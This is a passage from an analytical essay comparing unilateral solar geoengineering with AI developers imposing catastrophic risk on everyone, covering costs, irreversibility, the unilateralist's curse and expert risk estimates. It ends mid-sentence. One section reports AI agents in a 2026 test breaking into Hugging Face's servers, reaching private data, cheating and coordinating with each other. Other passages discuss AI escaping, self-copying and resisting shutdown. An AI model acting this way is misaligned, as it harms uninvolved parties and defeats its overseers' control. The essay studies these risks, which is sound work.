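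SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment* (Horton, 2024) argues that the benefits of cooling would be uncertain, take years to appear, and go to the whole world. Sanctions or military strikes could come at once and would fall on the deploying state. In the example of four countries, one country gained 5 from cooling that cost it 1. If sanctions then took away another 5, it would lose by going ahead, even though the aircraft were as cheap as before. Horton therefore expects a powerful country that wants cooling to look for partners first. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's similar finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

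### When a state might go ahead anyway

Much of the sceptical case comes from Horton, who wrote the 2011 and 2024 articles and was the first author of the 2025 paper. The case also depends on strong opposition, which may not appear. Governments that would fight a cooling of 3 °C might put up with 0.3 °C, or quietly welcome it. If neither superpower felt strongly, Horton and colleagues say, other capable states would have more room to act. A free driver could then keep cooling the planet until other states would no longer tolerate it, possibly well past the level most of them wanted.

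The 2025 paper also analyses an extreme programme, which would cool the planet by 1 °C by 2050. That is about 0.5 °C per decade, more than twice as fast as the planet is now warming, and Horton and colleagues do not consider it sensible. They concede that a smaller programme might alarm the superpowers less. A state could inject enough material to affect the whole planet while claiming that it was causing no significant harm abroad, and any of the ten could begin this way.

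A programme near the poles might be even easier to start. Ocean Visions' *State of Approach* gives a minimum injection height there of 12 to 13 km, which is below the ceiling of the business jets that Smith and Wagner rejected. Particles injected there would cool the planet less efficiently than those injected nearer the equator.

Horton and colleagues support their argument with three Cold War disputes, but they make two of them sound more reassuring than they are. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but France and China did not join. France announced the end of its atmospheric tests in 1974 and China ended its own in 1980, after years of foreign pressure and, apparently, some American help with testing underground. The superpowers eventually got their way, but two weaker states had resisted them for years, France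 for 11 and China for 17. A state that resisted for as long as France did could have 71 aircraft in service by the eleventh year of Smith and Wagner's programme.

The other case is Project West Ford, an American plan to put a belt of tiny copper wires into orbit to reflect military radio signals. The Soviet Union threatened to destroy the belt, but the United States went ahead despite the threat. After a failed attempt in 1961, it launched the belt successfully in 1963, and the Soviet Union responded with a letter to the United Nations. The wires were harmless compared with a change in the climate, so a rival might respond more forcefully to a cooling programme.

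Sanctions may also fail against a desperate government, because they deter it only if they would hurt more than the heat. A country that had lost several harvests in a row might accept penalties that would deter it today. Parson points out that no state would begin a major programme lightly, so a state that began one would probably believe that its vital interests were at stake. Its neighbours might feel just as strongly about the effects on them. India might be both desperate and capable, and its nuclear weapons would make an attack on its airfields extremely dangerous. But most countries highly vulnerable to climate change are not among the ten.

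Whether a weaker state could be stopped from acting alone also depends on relations between the United States and China. The Wire China (2022) warned that stopping a third country would probably be impossible unless the two worked together. If they were at odds, one might protect a country that the other opposed.

A superpower could act without being desperate. Nielsen (2025) agrees that the United States and China are powerful enough to deploy alone on a large scale, and Parson expected major powers to be tempted to develop the technology on their own and conceal their results. ACCF (2026), an American advocacy group, argues that the first country to develop it will have significant leverage if pressure to use it builds. In *Planetary Power*, Lazard (2026) sees states and companies increasingly pursuing a strategic edge.

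A Ukrainian news report, GSMinfo's *Вчені змоделювали, що буде, якщо людство спробує охолодити Землю*, describes a negotiation exercise at Queen Mary University of London with scientists, military personnel and former officials. The American and Chinese teams refused rules that might limit their own research, accused each other of secret work, partly without cause, and never reached an agreement. The organisers said the exercise was not a prophecy. It was also more about rivalry over a technology than disagreement about the right temperature, so it is better evidence of mistrust than of free driving.

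It therefore seems that either the United States or China could cool the planet alone, unless the other could stop it. Horton and colleagues think it is impossible to know in advance whether the other could. The remaining eight states could cool the planet alone only if the superpowers tolerated the programme or could not agree to stop it.

### Termination shock

A programme that lasted beyond its early years would become harder to end safely. If the flights stopped for good, the particles would soon fall out of the air, and the full effect of the greenhouse gases that had kept accumulating would warm the planet rapidly. This is called termination shock.

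The Royal Society expects the masked warming to return within a decade or two of a programme ending, so IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) exaggerates the speed when it describes the heat as striking "in a single, merciless blow". Even so, if 1 °C of masked warming returned in ten years, the temperature would rise more than four times as fast as it does now. The shock would be smaller if the programme had masked less warming. Ending Smith and Wagner's programme after one year would bring back 0.02 °C, which nobody would notice.

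A government that understands this has a reason not to start, because it would have to keep the cooling going through wars, recessions and changes of leadership. If sanctions or bombs grounded the aircraft after thirty years, its own people would suffer the rapid warming along with everyone else.

Once the programme is well established, the danger of sudden warming also helps to protect it. A rival that destroyed the fleet would suffer that warming too, so its threat to attack becomes less believable as the amount of masked warming grows. Opponents could stop a free driver most safely in the first few years, but the cooling would then be so slight that they might see little reason to take the risk.

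A programme can end without sudden warming if it winds down slowly while greenhouse gas levels fall. Even a sudden interruption need not be disastrous if it lasts only a few weeks, because most of the particles will still be in the air. Another country with suitable aircraft could also take over the flights, unless the free driver had kept the technology to itself.

### Make Sunsets and Stardust

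Private companies have so far been more active in public than governments. Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026) describes Make Sunsets, a small American start-up that sends weather balloons containing sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere and sells "Cooling Credits" online. It was still launching them in mid-2025.

Make Sunsets can use balloons to put particles in the stratosphere without international permission, but it has no realistic way to set the global temperature. Smith and Wagner estimated that balloons cost about $40,000 per ton of material, 28 times as much as the proposed aircraft. If each balloon carried 2 kg of sulfur dioxide, matching the first year of Smith and Wagner's programme would take 100 million launches and cool the planet by 0.02 °C.

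Stardust Solutions, a more ambitious company founded by three Israeli physicists in 2023, has raised $75 million, including a $60 million round led by the investment firm Lowercarbon Capital. It is developing its own silica-based particles to replace sulfur dioxide, and systems to disperse and monitor them. The company projects that 10 million tons of particles, released over several years, would cool the planet by 1.5 °C, and that the first phases would cost about $10 billion.

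Those are a developer's projections for its own product, and Horton and colleagues consider solid particles more scientifically uncertain than sulfur. The $75 million is only about 2 per cent of what Smith and Wagner expected a programme to spend before it began operating.

Stardust says it will not deploy its particles on its own. In documents released in April 2026, it said that it was concerned only with research and that any deployment must be based on international decisions. Young (2026) reports in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* that the company wants governments as customers. Its chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, told Marcus in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun* that governments should have every option available and that it would be irresponsible not to do the work now.

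Some critics doubt that a company should be doing this work. IO+ reports that critics including Douglas MacMartin of Cornell University think Stardust is moving much too fast, exaggerating its claims and keeping its materials secret. Mary Church of the Center for International Environmental Law calls solar geoengineering "inherently unpredictable". Smith and Wagner wrote in 2018 that commercial profit must not influence decisions about whether or how to cool the planet. Stardust's promise not to act alone does not answer that objection, because a company that hopes to sell cooling to governments has a financial interest in what they decide.

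Janos Pasztor, a former United Nations climate adviser whom Stardust hired to report on governance, warned that without strong regulation, a billionaire with close ties to a government, particularly that of the United States, could start cooling the planet without international agreement. If the government supported him, the sceptics' objection that it could stop a lone billionaire would no longer apply.

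Nobody has yet deliberately cooled the planet by a measurable amount. CounterPunch's *The Mad Scramble to Dim Sunlight* (2026) said in July that solar geoengineering had yet to affect global warming. According to Marcus, researchers have run only small outdoor experiments, and public opposition has ended several others, including a planned release of calcium carbonate dust over Sweden in 2021. Green's *A Fringe Climate Solution Moves Into the Mainstream* reports that no national government body has taken up the idea. Stardust had planned its first outdoor tests for as early as April 2026, but in October the Daily Tribune's *Chilling effect* (2026) still described its technology as untested.

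People have cooled the planet by accident. Roberts (2026), in *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*, estimates that particles from human activity, mostly sulfur pollution in the lower atmosphere, currently offset around 0.5 °C of warming. As countries burn less fossil fuel, some of this cooling will disappear.

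## Whether one AI developer could impose a risk on everyone

An AI developer would resemble a free driver if it gained more than it lost from deploying a dangerous system, and if others could not avoid or undo the danger. No published work seems to have applied the term "free driver" to AI, though several writers have come close to making the comparison.

Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, treats stratospheric geoengineering and artificial general intelligence (AGI) as examples of the same choice. AGI is AI that is intelligent across a wide range of domains, as people are. Either technology might greatly improve life but might also destroy civilisation, and humanity must decide whether to use it. Baum's precedent is the first atomic bomb test, in 1945. Some of the American physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end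 life on Earth. They thought the chance was exceptionally small but still recommended further work, and the test went ahead. Baum mostly asks what humanity should choose, but the 1945 test is relevant to free driving because one government's project made the choice for everyone.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) makes the closest comparison. It argues that in both geoengineering and AI, one actor could do something with global consequences, the possible benefits far exceed the direct costs, and governance is unclear or missing. Angle Journal's *Global risk the wildfire in the commons* (2015) raised a similar worry about geoengineering and biotechnology. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay on the economics of AI risk, compares AI to a pollution that some people believe is beneficial, which is close to Weitzman's gob.

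Free riding is a more familiar comparison. The philosopher Juvshik calls AI research an example of the free-rider problem, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) considers safety as something that benefits every country. The free-rider and free-driver descriptions overlap, because too little safety and too much danger can be the same outcome. Calling a developer a free driver adds the claim that it could create too much danger by itself, however careful the others were.

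### The cost of building at the frontier

Barrett's condition for free driving requires only that the benefit exceed the full cost, however high that cost is. Training a leading AI model is extremely expensive, but a company that expects to earn $2 trillion from a $500 billion project still meets the condition.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) put expected 2025 spending on AI infrastructure at over $300 billion for American companies and nearly $100 billion for China. The American figure is more than 130 times the $2.25 billion a year that Smith and Wagner estimated for the early years of a cooling programme. Estimates vary depending on what they include. Chatham House, a British institute, puts private AI investment in the United States at $110 billion, still almost 50 times the estimated annual cost of the cooling programme.

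Yet companies are building advanced AI despite its expense, while no country has used solar geoengineering, which is cheaper. AI Impacts estimates that a large country would gain about $10 billion a year, after costs, from cooling the planet. It attributes the restraint mainly to a lack of outdoor experiments, without which governments seem unwilling to rely on the method. AI developers have an easier path because they can test a system in their own data centres and sell what they have at each stage. Cost is therefore a poor predictor of which technology somebody will deploy alone.

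The developers' gains are still largely expectations. *What Big Tech refused to learn from Bob and Alice*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, describes the laboratories of San Francisco as "burning capital without precedent" while they look for their next round of funding. Investors may have good reasons to provide it. Suppose a system costs $100 billion to build and has a one in ten chance of earning $2 trillion. The expected return is $200 billion, so the project is attractive to anyone who can afford to lose the money, even though it will probably fail. If investors came to believe the chance was only one in 25, the expected return would fall to $80 billion and the project would lose its funding. A developer at the frontier can therefore be a free driver only as long as its investors remain optimistic.

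A developer also risks harming itself, unlike Weitzman's free driver, which gets exactly the climate it wants. The developer's own staff and owners would be among the victims of an AI catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of competition to build AGI, contrasts this with the usual theory of externalities, in which all the harm falls on a third party.

This exposure gives developers a reason to be careful, but they would bear only a tiny part of the harm. If 10,000 people own or work for a company and 8 billion people are at risk, the company's people would account for one in every 800,000 deaths. They would also receive a far larger share of the profits. A risk could therefore be worthwhile for them and terrible for everyone else, as is usual with an externality, even though they share the danger. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) also argues that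 frontier developers impose costs on others, and that an unregulated market will probably lead them to invest too little in safety.

Very few actors can work at this level. The United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's computing power for AI, according to an Oxford Martin estimate, and Chatham House finds that the United States and China together outspend everyone else. AI Impacts had expected the cost of AGI to limit the number of actors, but not to the largest countries alone. For now, AI looks more like geoengineering as Horton and colleagues described it, with only the two superpowers able to act against strong opposition. Unlike in geoengineering, though, several rival companies within a single country may be able to build a frontier system.

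### The cost of copying and deploying

A trained model consists of weights, the numbers that training has adjusted, and a computer can copy them like any other file. The money spent on training is gone whether or not the developer deploys the model, so the developer compares only the remaining costs, such as running the computers, with what deployment would earn. Weitzman's definition, under which the cost is too small to affect the choice, fits this decision much better than it fits the decision to train.

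*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) describes part of this change with a ratio called deployment friction, the cost of carrying out a decision reliably divided by the cost of producing it. For many earlier technologies the ratio was well above 1, because creating a capability was much easier than using it on a large scale. Online access and automated workflows lower the ratio for AI. In the paper's model, the rate at which a system issues decisions rises each period by αC/F, where C is the computing budget, F is the friction and α is a measure of efficiency. Halving the friction therefore doubles the increase. The paper assumes this relationship, so the model shows how lower friction could multiply an AI system's effects but not how quickly this is happening.

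A developer can keep a model's weights on its own computers and sell access, which makes it a hosted model, or publish the weights so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The economist Kenneth Rogoff writes that American firms largely rely on proprietary technology, whereas China has increasingly embraced open-source AI (*Kenneth Rogoff warns that the quest for AI dominance is driving governments*). *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts nuclear fission, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread cheaply once someone releases the weights.

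People without the weights can also wait for training to become cheaper. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, cite research in which the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expects any costly capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly one year. The gap between the two rates becomes enormous when they continue for several years. For a system that costs $1 billion to train today, they imply these prices:

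| Years from now | Tenfold fall every two years | Tenfold fall every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $316 million | $100 million |
| 2 | $100 million | $10 million |
| 4 | $10 million | $100,000 |

Many companies and most governments could pay for the training at $100 million, and a small business could at $100,000. The faster rate may be too high because it assumes that algorithms improve by 400 per cent a year. That is a fivefold gain, so the price of computing would also have to halve each year to produce a tenfold gain. Neither rate is certain to continue.

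Latecomers would be behind the leading developers, which offers some protection. If a latecomer's AI system can find flaws in software, for instance, the software's owners may have had a year or two to find and repair them with a better system. But some dangers depend on what a system can do, regardless of how it compares with others. A system that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2026 could do the same in 2030, when it might be far from the best.

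The number of actors able to deploy advanced AI is likely to grow faster than the number able to deploy geoengineering. AI Impacts expects technological progress to make both easier, but notes that aircraft prices are not falling as quickly as computer prices. Actors who acquire AI later may also be harder to detect. Parson argues that rivals could see and attack a geoengineering fleet. This argument would apply well to a huge data centre, but poorly to a copied model running on a few ordinary-looking servers.

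### Harms that nobody can avoid

Much of the harm that AI does today falls on its users and on people who deal with them. The New Indian Express mentions a chatbot that New York City launched for small businesses in 2023, which wrongly told employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips. A worker might lose money this way without using the chatbot. Still, employers could ignore the advice, the city could withdraw the service, and people in other countries were unaffected.

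Other harms cross borders. Ho and colleagues warn that criminals could use AI to develop chemical weapons or attack critical infrastructure anywhere in the world. The researchers doubt that national rules alone would be enough, because a state that regulated its own companies strictly would still be exposed to systems built in other countries. People can partly defend themselves by securing their computers or controlling access to dangerous chemicals, but these defences cost money and may fail.

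Loss of control over a very powerful AI would most closely resemble stratospheric cooling. If a misaligned AI could defeat any attempt to stop it, the harm would be a public bad in the full sense, because neither refusing to use the product nor banning it at home would protect anyone.

Whether any AI could have that reach is much less certain than whether particles can cool the planet. Baum traces the fear to the claims that the most intelligent agents tend to have the most power and that an AGI could become far more intelligent than people, perhaps by designing a better AGI that designed a better one in turn. He does not present this reasoning as established, and a critic could reject either claim. An AI might still need factories and human cooperation that intelligence alone would not provide, or each improvement might be harder to achieve than the last. If either objection is right, a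 reckless developer could still do great damage, but much of the world might be able to avoid it.

The evidence about probability consists mostly of expert opinion. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden report in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that over a third of the AI researchers in a 2022 survey thought AI could trigger a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, but they acknowledge that there is no scientific consensus on how likely human extinction is. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the developer Anthropic, personally puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). His figure is still a judgement, although he has access to information that outsiders lack. AI researchers have no comparable event to study, whereas geoengineers can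 examine what Pinatubo did to the climate.

A developer might also cause a catastrophe without choosing to deploy anything. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) classifies the ways people might deploy an AI that humanity could not survive. It distinguishes cases where several teams fail to coordinate, where a system is deployed without its developers' permission, and where the developers permit the deployment. Only a deliberate deployment matches free driving exactly, because a free driver chooses the level that everyone gets. But an accidental deployment may follow from a deliberate choice about precautions. A developer that saves money on security, for example, has decided how much danger other people will face.

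### Agents that reached outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents taking part in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions on its own. The New Indian Express reports that investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, counted about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and reached private data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but it had reduced their safeguards for the test. OpenAI concluded in its own report that training had inadvertently rewarded the models for cheating and for communicating with each other.

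OpenAI's agents also affected people with even less connection to the company. According to the same column, the agents made more than 15,000 edits, starting in May, to DseWiki, a 25-year-old German wiki about programming. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had reached other organisations' systems without permission. Because two leading developers caused the same kind of trouble within a few months, it is harder to blame a single careless company.

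These cases are good evidence that a developer's experiments can affect people who never agreed to take part. Hugging Face could not opt out of OpenAI's test because it did not know it was involved. The cases are much weaker evidence that a developer could cause a catastrophe. The reported damage was to particular computers, websites and data, and an AI that can break into a company is very different from one that nobody can stop.

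They are not clear cases of free driving either. OpenAI did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face and had nothing to gain from it, so the attack was closer to an industrial accident. But OpenAI did choose to run a risky test with fewer safeguards. The knowledge it hoped to gain would have belonged to OpenAI, while others bore part of the risk.

RAND, an American research institute, expects misbehaving AI to become a constant background risk worldwide, with incidents ranging from minor mistakes to physical damage. Rogoff (2026), in *The AI arms race is putting safety last*, treats the Hugging Face attack as a warning about hazards that no country can contain. The attack supports that warning only indirectly, by showing that a developer can misjudge how well it has isolated its agents. The same mistake with a far more capable system could have far worse consequences.

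### One reckless developer among five

When several developers take risks at once, the danger to everyone depends on how the risks combine. Suppose five developers each deploy a powerful AI system. Four are careful, and each has a 1 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe, while the fifth is reckless and has a 20 per cent chance. These numbers are invented, but Hubinger's estimate suggests they are not absurdly high.

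The world escapes only if all five avoid a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the probability of that is

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.768

so the joint risk is 23.2 per cent. Without the reckless developer it would be 3.9 per cent. The same calculation gives the joint risk for other groups:

| Who deploys | Joint risk |
|---|---|
| Four careful developers and one reckless | 23.2% |
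| Three careful developers and one reckless | 22.4% |
| The reckless developer alone | 20.0% |
| Five careful developers | 4.9% |
| Four careful developers | 3.9% |
| Twenty-two careful developers | 19.8% |

If one of the careful developers stops altogether, the risk to everyone else falls by only 0.8 percentage points. If the reckless developer becomes as careful as the others, it falls by about 18 points. The example resembles free driving mainly because the careful developers can do very little to reduce the total risk through their own behaviour. Even if all four stopped, it would still be 20 per cent.

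The last row of the table shows that twenty-two careful developers are together about as dangerous as one reckless developer, which is a reason not to concentrate only on the worst developer. If the cost of training falls as quickly as Ho and colleagues report, the number of developers could become as important as the behaviour of any one of them.

There are good reasons to doubt that the risks are independent, since developers may use similar methods and so share the same undiscovered flaw. But the assumption of independence has little effect on the result here. If the careful developers' systems would fail only in circumstances where the reckless developer's system also failed, the joint risk would be 20 per cent, the same as the largest single risk. This is Hirshleifer's best-shot rule with danger in place of effort. If no two systems could fail together, the risks would add up to 24 per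 cent. Any other pattern gives a joint risk between these two figures, and in every case the reckless developer adds between 16 and 20 percentage points.

The individual percentages are a more serious difficulty, because one developer's actions could change another's risk. Careful developers might build AI systems that detect and contain a dangerous one. If those systems halved the reckless developer's risk to 10 per cent, the joint risk would fall to 13.5 per cent. That is below the 20 per cent risk from the reckless developer alone, so the extra developers would have made the world safer. Competition could instead raise the risk, if careful developers became less careful in order to keep up.

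The example also treats each deployment as a single gamble. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that catastrophic risks could arise at many stages, including long after someone has built AGI, and that people could still misuse a successfully aligned system. Several independent dangers make a catastrophe more likely than any one of them would. If the percentages in the example applied to each year instead of to each deployment, the joint risk over ten years would be about 93 per cent with the reckless developer and 33 per cent without it. Even careful developers would then impose a very large risk on everyone by continuing.

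Unlike Weitzman's free driver, a reckless AI developer has no reason to hold back when others have already created some danger. A country that wants 10 units of cooling produces less if its neighbours have already produced some, as the keenest players did in the Wyoming experiment. The developer wants the capability or the profit, and the danger is a by-product. The total risk can therefore rise above the level that even the least cautious developer would have accepted. In the example, everyone faces a risk of 23.2 per cent, although no developer decided to run a risk above 20 per cent.

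### Undoing a deployment

Weitzman assumed that no nation could lower the level of the gob. How well this describes AI depends on the way a developer deploys it:

| | What would stop it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Particles in the stratosphere | Ending the injections | Some particles for a year or two, then the warming they had masked |
| Hosted model | The developer withdrawing access | Harm already done, and the needs of people who relied on the model |
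| Released weights | Finding and deleting every copy | Any copy that somebody kept |
| AI outside its developer's control | Possibly shutting down the computers it used | Unknown |

Flights must continue to maintain the cooling, so a country that misjudged how much cooling it wanted could fly fewer missions the following year. It could also stop altogether, but the risk of termination shock (rapid warming) grows with the amount of masked warming, which *The Geoengineering Put* calls "ecological debt".

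A hosted model is similar. The developer can switch it off in an afternoon, and a government with authority over the developer can order it to do so. But as with any essential service, withdrawal becomes more disruptive as hospitals, banks and armies build their work around the model. Baum gives an extreme example from the film *Transcendence*, in which people persuade an AGI to shut itself down and lose the internet as a result. He notes that one could argue they would have been better off leaving it running.

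Withdrawing a model also does not reverse what it has already done. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* defines φ as the share of a system's decisions that can change things without anyone outside the system substantively reversing the change. This share is low for a model that only gives advice, because a person can still reject the advice, and high for a model that directly carries out irreversible actions. One hosted model could therefore leave much more lasting damage than another that is equally easy to switch off.

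Released weights differ from both the sunshade and the hosted model because the developer cannot recall them after thousands of people have downloaded them. A court order in one country will not reach every copy. The files do not decay as particles do, and a better model may make them obsolete without making them harmless. Weitzman's assumption is more accurate for this kind of deployment than for geoengineering.

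The comparison also weakens because a developer that releases a model's weights gives up control over how they are used. A country with a fleet of aircraft can keep adjusting the temperature, but after the weights are released, the level of danger depends on everyone who has a copy, including people who may remove the model's safeguards or train it further. If the developer has underestimated the danger, it cannot correct the mistake itself.

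Other people can still reduce the harm from a released model by repairing the software flaws it can find or restricting the materials someone would need to act on its instructions. These measures don't remove the model from circulation, just as a sea wall doesn't lower the sea, and the people who pay for them may have had no part in the release.

A developer can also impose a risk on everyone unintentionally, by losing control of a model. If thieves copied the weights of a hosted model, its deployment would become about as irreversible as a public release. An AI that escaped and copied itself to other computers could be even harder to remove, because it might resist.

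## Different preferences and different estimates of risk

One actor may go ahead over everyone else's objections because it wants a different outcome, like the country in Weitzman's model that wants ten units of cooling when most of its neighbours want far less. Or it may want the same outcome as the others but be more optimistic about the chance of getting it. The difference matters for AI because no developer wants a catastrophe, so a developer that risks one may have misjudged the odds. Better evidence could change that developer's mind, but not that of Weitzman's free driver, which already knows what its cooling will do.

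### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers actors who can each take a step that affects all of them, and who each decide by their own estimate of the common good. In one example, twenty countries can release sulfate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth estimates that it would do more good than harm, and cools the planet by almost a degree. The most optimistic country has then decided for everyone, even though the most optimistic estimate in a group is usually too high.

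Suppose that the step is in fact harmful and that each actor has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all n actors refrain is 0.9ⁿ, and the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ:

| Actors able to take the step | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

Even when nobody is selfish and each actor is right nine times out of ten, a group of ten takes the harmful step about two times in three. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth.

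The curse is worst for steps that are only moderately harmful compared with the uncertainty about them. In the paper's model, an actor's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and the actor goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If a typical error (one standard deviation) is 1 and the true value is −1, a single actor mistakenly goes ahead 16 per cent of the time, and at least one actor in a group of five does so 58 per cent of the time. At a true value of −2, those figures fall to 2 and 11 per cent.

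If the five actors share their evidence and average their estimates before deciding, many of the errors cancel, and at a true value of −1 the group makes the wrong decision only about 1 per cent of the time. Averaging helps much less if the errors are not independent, as when all five developers rely on the same flawed safety test. Real AI developers also read the same research and hire each other's staff.

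*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses "unilateralist's curse" for a somewhat different situation, in which a developer that trusts itself more than its rival deploys sooner when the possible catastrophe is worse. That result depends on rivalry, whereas the original curse would arise even among actors who had no wish to be first.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose that anyone acting for the common good in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They call this the principle of conformity. One way to follow it is to pool evidence, but sometimes the actors cannot identify each other or the evidence is dangerous to share.

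An actor can also correct its estimate without talking to anyone, by asking what the step would probably be worth if every other actor had considered it and declined. In one version of the model, a lone actor should go ahead if its estimate is above zero, but each of two actors should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is above 1.

Finally, an actor can keep its own opinion and let the group decide. With five actors who each have a 10 per cent chance of error, a majority vote approves the harmful step less than 1 per cent of the time. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. They settled on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February.

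The main objection is that the principle can also block good actions. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most of the people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Suppose five people could each take a valuable but unconventional step, and each has a 30 per cent chance of seeing its value. Somebody takes the step 83 per cent of the time if they act independently, but a majority approves it only 16 per cent of the time if they vote.

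Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong, such as Thomas Austin, the landowner who released rabbits in Australia in 1859. They add that a vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted Ellsberg to leak the papers. These replies weaken the objection but don't remove it, because the principle makes things worse wherever a group is already too cautious. The case for the principle is stronger when a step can't be undone, since a group that wrongly rejects a good AI system can usually approve it later. Even then, people may die while they wait for medicines the system could have found.

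The principle also applies only to actors who care about the common good, so a free driver that is content to make others worse off has no reason to follow it.

### How far experts disagree about AI

Expert estimates of the danger from AI differ enough to make the curse a serious possibility. In the latest AI Impacts survey, AI researchers estimated how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

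Only about a tenth of the researchers invited to take the survey replied, and it probably under-represents frontier companies, whose researchers now publish less. The answers date from December 2024, although the results appeared in September 2026. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the previous round, which produced a median of 5 per cent, framed the question.

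Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to estimate risks from AI over the next five years. On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, at 21.5 per cent, or about 12 per cent if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, so these are not estimates of the chance of extinction. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament's estimate of roughly 3 per cent for extinction caused by AI this century.

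Their project was a Delphi study, in which experts answered in several rounds and saw each other's ratings and reasons in between. It therefore gives some indication of whether sharing evidence ends disagreement about AI. After three rounds, the experts still differed sharply over how likely the worst outcomes were, especially for dangers without historical precedent, such as misaligned AI. But they had exchanged opinions and arguments, and developers who pooled confidential test results might agree more. Bostrom and colleagues also expected some disagreements to remain after full discussion. They cite Robert Aumann's theorem that perfectly rational people who know each other's conclusions cannot disagree, but it applies only if those people began with the same assumptions.

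Some people who have worked at the leading developers give much higher figures. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent. It also reports an estimate of 70 per cent within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, which assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

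A low estimate of the risk is unlikely to be the only reason AI companies continue, because some of their staff think the danger is high. Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, says the people building AI sincerely believe that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), though he can't speak for all of his former colleagues. In an interview reported in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and says he would leave if he did not believe that his work reduced the danger.

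### How much risk is worth taking

An actor might deploy advanced AI because the benefits seem worth the danger. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; later version in *American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024), Jones asks how large a risk of extinction society should accept in return for AI's benefits. He imagines a planner who adds up everyone's welfare and counts death as zero welfare. A commentary on his paper, *modifying jones ai dilemma model*, calls the assumption that society could decide collectively "a big if". The model still shows why people with identical evidence might disagree.

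The answer depends heavily on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Jones measures it with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 2 and the average American's consumption today is 1, the welfare from a year of life at consumption c is

7 − 1/c

Jones bases the 7 on an estimate that Americans value a year of life at about six times their annual consumption. Welfare is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles, and 6.9 if it rises tenfold. It cannot exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would raise the welfare from a year of life by only a sixth. If γ is 1, welfare has no upper limit, and very large gains in wealth can justify very large risks.

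In one version of the model, AI kills everyone immediately with probability δ. Otherwise, it permanently raises economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year. People have a 1 per cent chance of dying from other causes each year, which gives them a life expectancy of 100 years, and the planner discounts future welfare by another 1 per cent a year. If γ is 2, total welfare per person is

without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325

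with AI, if nobody dies: 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7

The 0.02 is the discount rate plus the death rate, and the second denominator in each line also includes the growth rate. The gamble is worthwhile if (1 − δ) × 341.7 is greater than 325, so δ must be below 4.9 per cent. If AI also halved the death rate, the second total would rise to 458 and the acceptable risk to 29 per cent.

These are the highest risks that Jones's planner would accept:

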